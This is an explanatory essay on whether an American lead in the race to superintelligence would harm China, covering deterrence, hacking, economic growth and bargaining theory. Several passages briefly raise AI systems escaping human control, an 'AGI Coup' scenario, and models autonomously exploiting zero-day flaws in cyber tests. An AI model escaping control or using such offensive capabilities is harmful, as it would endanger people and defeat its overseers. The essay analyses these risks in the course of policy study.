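# Would a US lead in the race to superintelligence leave China worse off? Compute gaps, secret algorithms and the case for catching up

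## The question and what "worse off" means

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and American companies are ahead. Some of those companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley describe the two countries as racing toward it, and they write mostly about what the United States would lose by coming second. Fewer consider the race from China's side. If the United States builds superintelligence first, China might lose power, safety or wealth. It might also lose little, or end up better off than it is today.

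In November 2026, US President Donald Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping at a summit in Shenzhen. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Trump said the next day that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. In the same week, Liu and Widder (2026) asked in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* how real the race is.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. An AGI could do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do, so one system could do the work of a competent accountant, programmer or laboratory researcher. A superintelligence would outclass the best people in nearly all such fields, as chess programs already outclass grandmasters. The *2024 Report to Congress* from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises American lawmakers, uses "AGI" to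 mean superintelligence, defining it as AI that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centers. Algorithmic progress means better methods that get the same performance from less compute. If a company needs 10,000 chips for three months to train a model, and a year later can train an equally good one on 5,000 chips in the same time, its methods have become twice as efficient. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so a country with fewer chips can keep up with one that has more if its methods are better. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that American methods might soon give the US as much advantage as a cluster of chips ten or even a hundred times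 bigger.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces its more capable successors. A model finds a better way to train models, engineers use that method to train the next model, and that model finds a better method still. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz explains that the cycle might run fast because a company can make many copies of an AI researcher, and the copies can think faster than people. Writers call a very rapid series of these cycles an intelligence explosion. Companies in both the US and China have this ambition. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs.

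A lead is the time a trailing country needs to match what the leading country's best model can do today. If an American model first manages some task in January and a Chinese model first manages it in August, the lead on that task is seven months. On another task it may be two months, or China may be ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, criticizes people who talk about "leading in AI" without saying on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. If progress speeds up, the same seven-month lead also means a growing difference in ability. Aschenbrenner thinks that during an intelligence explosion a few months could separate AI at roughly human level from AI well beyond it.

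### Worse off than what?

A country can become worse off in absolute terms, when its people become poorer or less safe, or in relative terms, when it becomes weaker compared with other countries. Often only one of these happens. Aschenbrenner finds it plausible that superintelligence could push economic growth into the tens of percent a year. If two economies start at the same size, and the leader's grows by 30 percent a year while the follower's grows by 5 percent (figures picked only for illustration), then after ten years the follower's economy is 63 percent bigger than it was but about 12 percent of the size of the leader's.

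The winner of a race can also gain power over its rival while both become less safe. Only the United States had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and the monopoly gave it unequalled influence. But the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than ever before, according to the AI Frontiers commentary *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025).

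Losing power relative to other states matters mainly because a state needs power to protect itself. Many rich countries live comfortably beside much stronger ones, so a state can fall behind without disaster. Falling behind becomes a disaster when it leads to disempowerment, meaning the state can no longer protect itself and decide its own affairs. The stronger state then controls how secure the weaker state's new wealth is.

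The answer also depends on what would have happened otherwise. It is more useful to compare an American lead with futures in which China leads, the two countries run level, or neither builds superintelligence than with China as it is now, as people often do. A world with superintelligence under human control would probably be richer than the present one whoever built it, so a comparison with the present makes an American lead look better for China than it is. The table compares an American lead with each of the three alternatives.

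| If the alternative is that... | China's power relative to the United States | China's wealth and safety |
|---|---|---|
| China leads | Much lower under a US lead | Probably lower, unless a Chinese project would have been the likelier one to lose control of its AI |
| The two run level | Lower | Unclear: perhaps less wealth, but perhaps also less danger than in a very close race |
| Neither builds superintelligence | Probably lower | Richer if the benefits reach China, but exposed to dangers it would otherwise have avoided |

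The middle row is the most disputed. Aschenbrenner argues that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, whereas a two-year lead would let the United States slow down at the dangerous moments. An AI that escaped human control would threaten Chinese people as much as Americans, so if he is right, China has something to gain from a large American lead. There are two good reasons to doubt this. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that the argument depends on a US government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, observe that a state that cannot keep up in an arms race may attack its rival's program instead. A wide gap could therefore cause a war that a narrow one would not.

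Katzke and Futerman think both countries would be better off if nobody built superintelligence. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it is confident that the other is holding back too, and races only out of fear. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side prefers to race whatever the other does. They propose an agreement with inspections. But Rendall and colleagues expect algorithms to improve until someone can build superintelligence on widely available hardware, in which case restraint would only delay it.

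Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), analysts at the American research organisation RAND, describe a larger set of eight futures in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They chose the futures for their impact rather than their probability and tested them in 26 interviews. AGI strengthens the United States in "The New '90s" and China in "Authoritarian Advantage", while in "The Corked Bottle" its development stops. In two futures that have no counterpart in the table, "The Wild Frontier" and "The AGI Coup", both powers end up weaker. Comparing leading with trailing is of little use in those two, because neither position helps.

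### Party, state and people

"China" can mean the Chinese Communist Party, the Chinese state or 1.4 billion people, and an American lead would affect them differently. The clearest example is the "entente strategy" that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, described in an October 2024 essay. As Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* summarises it, a group of allied democracies would build powerful AI quickly and limit their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then either become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits, or confront a superior, AI-equipped military.

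If Beijing accepted, the Party would lose its monopoly on power, which is about the worst outcome for it. Chinese citizens might gain new medicines, higher incomes and a vote. The state would keep its territory and perhaps its army, but it would have changed its constitution under foreign pressure, and so would hardly be deciding its own affairs. If Beijing refused, the Party would keep its position for as long as it could hold out, but the population would miss out on those benefits and face the risk of war. These gains for citizens are an American executive's idea of what they would want, and many citizens might see a forced change of government as a loss.

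If China leads, the Party could gain a great deal while ordinary Chinese people end up worse off. Aschenbrenner warns that a ruler with superintelligence could run a police force and an army of perfectly obedient machines, and so remove the threat of coups and popular revolts for good. Ordinary people would then lose their last means of getting rid of the Party. *China won't win the AI race* adds that some people fear the same development in the United States. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* judges outcomes mostly by welfare and finds some of the usual objections to Party rule less decisive in the long run than they look. But it concedes that such a future looks considerably worse to anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake.

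Most writing about the race is about states. Katzke and Futerman, for example, model governments as rational actors that put their own survival first. That simplification is reasonable for questions of war and deterrence, but it works less well when the Communist Party's survival and China's are different things.

### Where the question came from

The idea that the first builder of superintelligence could dominate everyone else predates the rivalry over building it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a superiority great enough to permit "complete world domination" (quoted by Mateusz). Later writers have adjusted the term. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds duration, defining the advantage as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely.

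American worries about China developed separately. According to Transformer, they began in 2017, when China's government announced that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The two lines of thought merged after ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Officials in the Biden administration adopted the view that whoever reached AGI first would seize lasting dominance, and they tried to slow China down by restricting its supply of chips.

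Aschenbrenner gave the view its most widely read form in 2024, when he claimed that a lead of a year or more could be militarily decisive. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission brought the view to Congress in a report, approved by all twelve commissioners, whose first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the report offered no evidence that the Chinese government was pursuing AGI to gain a decisive advantage, as Mateusz recounts. A year later the commission wrote in similar terms that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI "will control the encryption of the digital economy", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

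An October 2026 paper by Rendall and colleagues brings the argument into the academic study of international relations. They argue that by racing, the United States risks losing the race, setting off a war, or losing control of AI altogether, and that China does not yet appear to be racing. In their reading, Aschenbrenner's plan seems to depend on Washington being able to use superintelligence either to intimidate the Chinese government into accepting US safety rules or to disarm and overthrow it with acceptable losses. They doubt that this would work, but it fairly describes what a reader in Beijing has to fear.

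### What the pessimistic answer needs

The claim that trailing would disempower China requires four things to be true: the American lead is real, it lasts, it turns into power over China, and someone uses that power against China. Mateusz breaks down the American case for racing in a similar way and complains that people argue about its conclusion while taking its premises for granted. People often treat the claim about China the same way, even though it can be no more probable than the least probable of its four parts.

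Whether the US lead is real depends on what is being compared. US models are currently only months ahead of China's. But *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, warns that even successful limits on China's training compute may not stop it from building AI advantages on its factories and the data they produce. The United States could therefore lead in AI models while trailing in the use of AI in manufacturing.

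How long the lead has to last depends on the pace of progress. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence raised military capability gradually, other states could keep rough parity through their own projects, so a decisive advantage needs a very sudden jump. Some analysts expect a small early lead to compound into a large one, and *Demonstrating Restraint* takes that possibility seriously. Others think spying would erase the lead before it mattered.

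A large and lasting lead in AI would not by itself give the United States power over a nuclear-armed country. Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and failed to get its way in either. Katzke and Futerman's test is whether superintelligence could stop a nuclear power from credibly threatening to retaliate. If it could not, an American lead might strengthen Washington's position in negotiations but still leave China able to refuse its demands.

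The fourth claim, about intentions, is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because a government that could disarm China would not have to do it. Threatening to would be enough, and even an unspoken threat might be. That is why *Demonstrating Restraint* looks for ways a leading country could constrain itself, such as writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the specifications its models follow. All of this assumes that the Americans control what they have built. If they lose control of it, China suffers along with everyone else, and an equally advanced Chinese project might not have protected it.

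## How an AI lead could become power over China

An American lead in AI would give the United States power over China only if better models sped up research, the research produced weapons or wealth that China could not match in time, and those weapons or that wealth made Beijing give way on things it cares about. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) names turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage as one of the main difficulties a US government AI project would face, and lists how to do it as an open research question.

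### From better models to coercion

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a lead in superintelligence would bring military superiority. The leading country would have billions of AI scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human scientist and working day and night. If it put them to work on weapons, they could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks armies without superintelligence would be "hopelessly outclassed" within years.

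For an AI lead to become power over China, the gap between American and Chinese models has to last while the US exploits it. Spying could close the gap. So could imitation, because a company that knows something is possible has less to discover than the company that did it first.

For the lead to become power, it must also speed up research of every kind, including research into weapons. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. How much a field speeds up depends on whether a shortage of good thinking holds it back. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon writes that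 in some fields the solution to a well-defined problem can lead almost at once to a new drug or vaccine. More intelligence helps less with problems that depend on information nobody has, or on getting large numbers of people to change what they do.

New weapons also have to be built and put into use. Fearon gives the example of an AI with a brilliant design for drone swarms. Somebody still has to build the factories and work out the many details of production, and then an army has to learn to use the drones, which takes many more decisions by people who disagree with one another. How much this weakens the argument depends on the kind of delay. If every new weapon takes five years to get from design to service in both countries, the American advantage arrives later but is no smaller, although China gets five years to steal the design or prepare for it. If an army can absorb only one new generation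 of equipment every ten years, that weakens the argument more, because the speed at which the AI invents the next generation then hardly matters. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would automate the factories as well.

Even once the weapons were in service, China would give way only if it feared them enough. Fearon compares conflict before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side usually won, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is much weaker. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion, and the United States has not noticeably succeeded in making it give them up. China is far stronger than North Korea, so the United States could force it to give way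 on its core interests only by finding a way to overcome its nuclear deterrent.

### Breaking China's nuclear deterrent

China can deter an attack as long as some of its nuclear weapons would survive to destroy American cities. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the former White House official Nikita Lalwani described three ways to take that ability away. An attacker could destroy every weapon at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate. Or it could build missile defenses good enough to stop any surviving weapons.

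Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* says a country would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could do this to every rival at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. This standard is narrower than Nick Bostrom's "complete world domination" and more useful, because military analysts can at least estimate whether a country meets it.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar and most other radiation, so navies mainly listen for them, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Some carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single boat might still lose its cities. AI could help by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, including sonar, detectors that pick up the magnetic disturbance around a steel hull, and satellites whose radar can show a wake on the surface. Pimpale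 (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, adds satellites with lasers, which in clear weather can detect submarines up to 200 meters down, and underwater drones that would follow each boat once a satellite had spotted it. The same radar satellites could look for the trucks that carry some of China's missiles. The United States plans to launch the first of a constellation of these radar satellites in 2028.

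Missile defense is also hard, because interceptors have less than half an hour to hit warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, and decoys usually cost much less than the interceptors used against them. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel, in which defenders stopped 99 percent of 300 missiles. But Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who joined Lalwani in the 80,000 Hours interview, warns against judging by Israel's Iron Dome, which protects small areas from small rockets. He says Washington has discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

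Pimpale thinks such projects have been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could make them affordable. His argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the defender can buy more interceptors. Pimpale believes that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by about 90%, even without better robots.

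That may be too optimistic. Pimpale relies on the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their budgets on research and development and another 21 or 22 percent on administration. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still spend between a third and a half of what they spend now. To cut spending to a tenth, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of parts and manufacturing. Pimpale gives some reason to think it might. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand, because so much of the price covers testing and design.

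#### Fearon's reply

Fearon doubts that any amount of intelligence would make a disarming strike safe to attempt. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work exactly as planned within the same few minutes, and nobody can rehearse the attack against the real target. An AI could run simulations, but it would have no good way to check whether they were right. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Most presidents would presumably still worry about what would happen if it had missed one.

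China could also respond, and many of its options are cheap. It could hang netting over roads and build dummy missile trucks. It could buy missiles that change course at random, which no AI can predict because random events, like coin tosses, depend on details the AI doesn't have. If the oceans became transparent, it could move submarines into Qinghai Lake, far inland. If missile defense became perfect, it could use underwater drones, as Russia plans to do with its nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon, or smuggle small bombs into American cities in advance. Fearon remarks that smugglers already get huge volumes of drugs past the authorities.

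Fearon and Pimpale mostly disagree about whether the country with stronger AI can solve the problem by outspending its rival. Pimpale expects the country with weaker AI to lose a spending contest, because each new silo would cost it more than the attacker would spend on the missile that destroys it. This argument is persuasive for silos and missiles in flight, but less so for netting, dummies and smuggled bombs, which cost little. Even with cheaper satellites, a president would not know whether they had found every weapon. If China has time to respond, Fearon has the better argument.

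China might not have time to adapt. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened country adapts. If it does, a "window of vulnerability" opens. Something like this happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised, though never good enough for a splendid first strike. China would notice new satellite constellations and interceptors years before they were complete, but it might not notice that American computers had become much better at analysing data that American satellites were already collecting. Better analysis is probably the most dangerous version of the nuclear route for China, because it requires no construction that would warn Beijing.

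China also has less room for error than Russia. It has only hundreds of missiles, and *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) names just the United States and Russia as clearly able to destroy the entire planet today.

The ability to destroy most, but not all, of China's nuclear weapons might also change American behavior. Most academics who study deterrence think that destroying 90 percent of an enemy's weapons is of little use, because the remaining 10 percent would still be devastating. But US policy has long been based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that being able to limit the damage makes American threats more believable. Better AI could therefore give Washington somewhat more leverage over Beijing, even if it never made a disarming strike safe.

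The countermeasures are also dangerous. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a frightened nuclear power might let lower-ranking officers launch weapons, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically if the leadership dies. It might even threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own soil, which no missile defense could prevent. Such steps would preserve China's deterrent but make an accidental nuclear war more likely. China could end up less safe than it is now even if nobody ever managed to disarm it.

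Aschenbrenner also argues that superintelligence might find something nobody has thought of, such as a way to deactivate every nuclear weapon remotely. This is difficult to rule out. Fearon answers that if we assume AI could do anything physically possible, we can't protect ourselves against it or say anything useful about policy. Racing would make no sense either, since nobody could trust even their own government with such a machine.

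### A head start in hacking

One country might get a usable advantage soonest in hacking, since software needs no factory. Aschenbrenner suggests that in a fast intelligence explosion a lead of months might be enough, partly because superhuman hackers could shut down the other side's armed forces. In 2026, an American company provided a small-scale test of how long such an advantage lasts.

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit zero-day flaws, which are weaknesses that a program's makers do not know about. Earlier models had sometimes found flaws but could rarely exploit them. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026), Mythos Preview did both in every major operating system and web browser, with no human help after the first instruction. Anthropic reported that the model had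 identified thousands of such flaws across critical infrastructure. The company gave access to a limited group of organisations through a program called Project Glasswing, rather than releasing the model to the public, so that they could first find and repair the weaknesses in their own systems.

OpenAI came close to matching Anthropic's Mythos Preview within weeks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models in simulated computer networks, including "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. By mid-May AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed it in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation,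 "Cooling Tower". Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the two models were about level on a range of other hacking benchmarks, which some people took as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos's abilities.

Anthropic was clearly ahead for only two or three weeks, and after that it led on some tests but not others. OpenAI, the rival that caught up, is also American, and China might have taken longer. Anthropic also used its lead mainly for defense, which a government at odds with China might not do.

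A government that used such a model against China's nuclear force would face a much harder target than AISI's simulations, which represent small, undefended office networks that the attacker has already entered. Nuclear powers spend heavily on protecting their command systems, run several separate networks and keep parts of them offline. An intruder who stays inside for long risks discovery, and the victim could take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI-assisted hackers might still disable early warning systems or disrupt the order to retaliate, though he stressed how uncertain this is. Even a delay could help by giving the attacker more time to find submarines and mobile launchers. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a country's warning systems outright, but he expects that AI could find ways to confuse or delay them. Even destroying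 the command system might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister that tell their commanders what to do if the country no longer exists.

Conventional forces are more exposed. Fearon accepts that a country could fight much better for a while if it cleared its own networks of intruders while blinding the enemy's, although he does not know whether this is realistic. The attacker would probably have to act quickly, because China could start closing the hole once it discovered how the Americans had got in. A cyber lead is therefore most useful at the start of an operation that relies on other means to finish.

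### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main example of what better technology can do in war is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had roughly equal numbers, though attackers usually want three to five times as many troops as an entrenched defender. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's: guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights that worked through dust storms. He believes a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce a similar advantage.

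The size of the advantage is the length of the lead multiplied by how many times faster than normal technology is advancing, provided the leader keeps up that pace throughout its lead. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal speed. At that speed, a two-year lead is worth 20 years of progress and a three-year lead is worth 30, which fits his comparison. A one-year lead, the lower end of his range, is worth only ten, so it fits only if technology advances at least 20 times faster than normal. A seven-month lead at ten times the normal speed would be worth about six years, which would help in a battle but would be a much smaller advantage than the one in the Gulf War.

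The 20-to-30-year lead in the example was also a lead in equipment already in service. The coalition's soldiers had large numbers of guided bombs and night sights and had trained with them. Designs alone for better weapons would not have helped them in the desert. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, a recent report compared a country that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Like the coalition, the Conquistadors already had their steel with them when they fought.

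The largest difference is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Fearon expects AI to matter a lot in wars over territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh, and the first army to use more advanced AI well might make similar gains. He also guesses that AI would help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground while machines look for targets. If so, an American lead would help the United States defend Taiwan or its Pacific bases more than it would help it attack the Chinese mainland.

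Goldstein and Salib similarly conclude that a United States that had fallen behind China would lose the power to police the globe but could still defend its own territory. Nuclear threats are believable only when the stakes are very high, which is why American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. If China were the country behind, it would probably be safe from invasion but would have trouble getting its way in the South China Sea or protecting a friendly government far from its borders. Taiwan falls between these cases. Foreigners may see it as a regional dispute, but Fearon lists it with Berlin and Cuba among the issues over which states have cared enough to run nuclear risks. A stronger American military there could persuade Beijing to back down, or it could lead Beijing to run greater nuclear risks.

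### Outgrowing China without a war

The United States might also become dominant by getting rich, without attacking or openly threatening anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) works through this possibility. Economies today grow roughly exponentially, and if two of them grow at the same rate, the ratio between them never changes. AI and robots could alter this by letting a country turn its output directly into more workers. More workers produce more output, which pays for still more workers, so the growth rate itself keeps rising. Forethought models each economy as

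Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting size, t is time and k sets the pace. In this model an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the bigger economy pulls away. Suppose that two economies start at 60 and 40, and k is 0.001 (numbers picked only for illustration). At first they grow by 6 and 4 percent a year. After ten years they have reached 150 and 67. After 16 years they are at 1,500 and 111, and the larger one produces 93 percent of the total. Shortly after that the formula goes to infinity, which real economies cannot do. Forethought also points out that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth by much at all.

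But if the United States produces 25 percent of world output, the countries that produce the other 75 percent can trade with one another and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world combined. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share of the world economy increased eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would put the United States at about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

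No country makes everything it needs, and a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A country with most of the world's economy could still recover first, or get better terms by threatening to cut off trade. Forethought does not see dependence on trade as a serious obstacle.

It takes the spread of technology much more seriously. Countries that are behind can copy, which is easier than inventing. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, the announcement alone made similar systems easier to build. Companies that sell access to an AI let customers learn from its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. American AI would also earn the most by working with foreign factories and workers, so much of the new machinery would end up outside the United States. To prevent all this, Washington would have to stop American companies from making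 some of their most profitable sales. Forethought thinks the United States and its allies would most likely do this by extending their existing export controls on AI chips.

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrial countries pulled away from the rest, and aims for "American AI dominance". But the plan also includes exporting American technology, which helps other countries keep up, even when the customers are allies. Another White House paper, *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), repeats the economist Robin Hanson's view that AI able to do every human task would bring explosive growth, and treats such a world as largely beyond the reach of economic analysis.

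A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects technology to spread less easily than Forethought does, arguing that once AI systems do all the sensitive research, no human employees will be left to leak it or spy on it. Even a small country could then outgrow the world if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it.

The effect on China would depend on what the leader did with its wealth. Even if the leader's economy outgrew China's, China could still be richer than it is today, and its nuclear weapons would protect it from invasion, as North Korea's do. But it would have little say in world trade or international rules, and it might find its lower position hard to reverse. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Forethought suggests that a country with a temporary lead could claim most of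 the rest by getting into space first. A rival with ten times China's output could also afford Pimpale's satellites and interceptors at almost any price, so its economic lead might eventually let it overcome China's nuclear deterrent.

### How long a lead each route needs

Few writers say how long a lead would have to last. Aschenbrenner gives figures, and we can work out a rough answer for the others. Forethought estimates that physical capital such as machines and factories would double about once a year soon after AGI. If American output doubled at that rate while everyone else's stood still, the United States would go from a quarter of world output to a half in about 19 months. It would take longer if other countries were growing too.

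| Route | Lead that its supporters give or imply | What could make it too short |
|---|---|---|
| Disarming strike or missile defense | Situational Awareness: a couple of years, or possibly months in a fast intelligence explosion. Pimpale: no figure, but long enough to build satellites, drones and interceptors, so probably years | China adds decoys and hides weapons faster than the United States can find them |
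| Hacking | Situational Awareness: possibly months | Rivals catch up within weeks, as GPT-5.5 did on many tests, and parts of nuclear command systems are offline |
| Conventional war | Situational Awareness: one to three years, worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary technology | New weapons take years to enter service, and China has nuclear weapons |
| Outgrowing the world | Forethought: no figure, but its growth estimate implies at least a year and a half. The LessWrong commenter: certainly years, perhaps months | Technology spreads to China through trade, copying and spying |

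Nearly all the figures assume that AI speeds up progress at least tenfold. If AI only doubles the pace, a 20-year advantage in weapons requires a ten-year lead. The routes that need only a short lead also achieve the least by themselves. A lead of a few months might be enough to break into Chinese networks, but the routes that would leave China unable to refuse American demands mostly involve building things, which China could see happening.

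The technology analyst Dan Wang doubts that a US monopoly on superintelligence would last that long. In an end-of-year letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he writes that China is behind "but not by years", and that its companies would probably follow closely if an American one reached superintelligence. He sees no reason why the United States would keep its monopoly unless the advantage is decisive immediately, since it could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

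Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy Institute essay, thinks the comparison with the bomb supports both sides. The Second World War would have ended differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it first. It is less clear that being second, or even third or fourth, made much difference in the Cold War. America had a monopoly on the bomb for four years, longer than any lead in the table, but did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy argues that American leaders held back because they did not want another war or the blame for starting one, and did not think the public would accept a surprise attack.

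## What China would face if the United States got there first

If the American lead did become power that China could not resist, Washington might hold back and let China share the benefits, or it might use that power to get what it wants from Beijing. The Americans might also lose control of the AI, and then neither government would have much influence over what happened. The Communist Party, the Chinese state and the Chinese people would fare differently in each case.

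### Restraint and shared benefits

The best case for ordinary Chinese people is that American companies sell them what superintelligence makes possible. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. A drug designed by an American AI would work just as well in China, and published science spreads easily across borders. Chinese shoppers would also benefit if American robots made goods more cheaply, though Chinese workers who now make those goods might lose their jobs.

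The Party could benefit from this too, since it takes credit for rising incomes. But the state's position would be weaker, because it would depend on a foreign power for things its people had come to rely on. How much weaker would depend on the form the benefits take. Nobody can take back the knowledge of how to make a vaccine once Chinese factories have it, but if Chinese hospitals rely on a model that runs in an American data center, Washington can cut them off overnight.

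Some Western writers want the United States to promise this kind of sharing, but such a promise is hard to make credible. *How to make the future better* suggests finding ways for Washington to commit credibly to sharing benefits and respecting other countries' sovereignty, so that those countries feel less need to race.

### Why Beijing might not believe a promise

War harms both sides, so there should nearly always be a peaceful deal that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gives two reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. The first is that they bluff and hide their strength. The second is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its future strength, because no court or police force will hold it to the deal.

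In Fearon's model, a rising state and a declining one divide something valuable every year, and if they fight, the winner keeps all of it for good. Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth 1 a year and 10 in total after discounting future years. The rising state would win a war 40 percent of the time today but 90 percent of the time from next year, and the declining state loses 1 by fighting, whoever wins. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 60 percent of 10, minus 1, which is 5. If it waits, a war next year is worth nothing to it, because 10 percent of 10, minus 1, is 0. The rising state can then demand everything, so the most it can offer for peace today is this year's whole prize, worth 1. The declining state therefore fights, although both would have been better off with a fair division that lasted.

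More generally, the declining state prefers to fight when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after its rise, c is what a war costs the declining state, and δ is the value of next year's prize relative to this year's. In the example δ is 0.9, so the left side is 0.41 and the right side only 0.01.

The declining state in this model attacks, Fearon writes, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept", even though neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other's aims. His example is 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia would have had every reason to push, and both sides knew it, so the promise was not worth making. In the same way, an American president could sincerely promise to respect China's independence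 and still not be believed, because later presidents could break the promise without penalty.

Nuclear weapons change the calculation. If a war does 50 in damage to the declining state instead of 1, fighting now leaves it with a net loss of 44, so it does better to wait even if it ends up with nothing. For China, the commitment problem therefore seems more likely to lead to a bad peace than to a war. A government might still fight if it values what it stands to lose more highly than the example assumes. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a state might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage.

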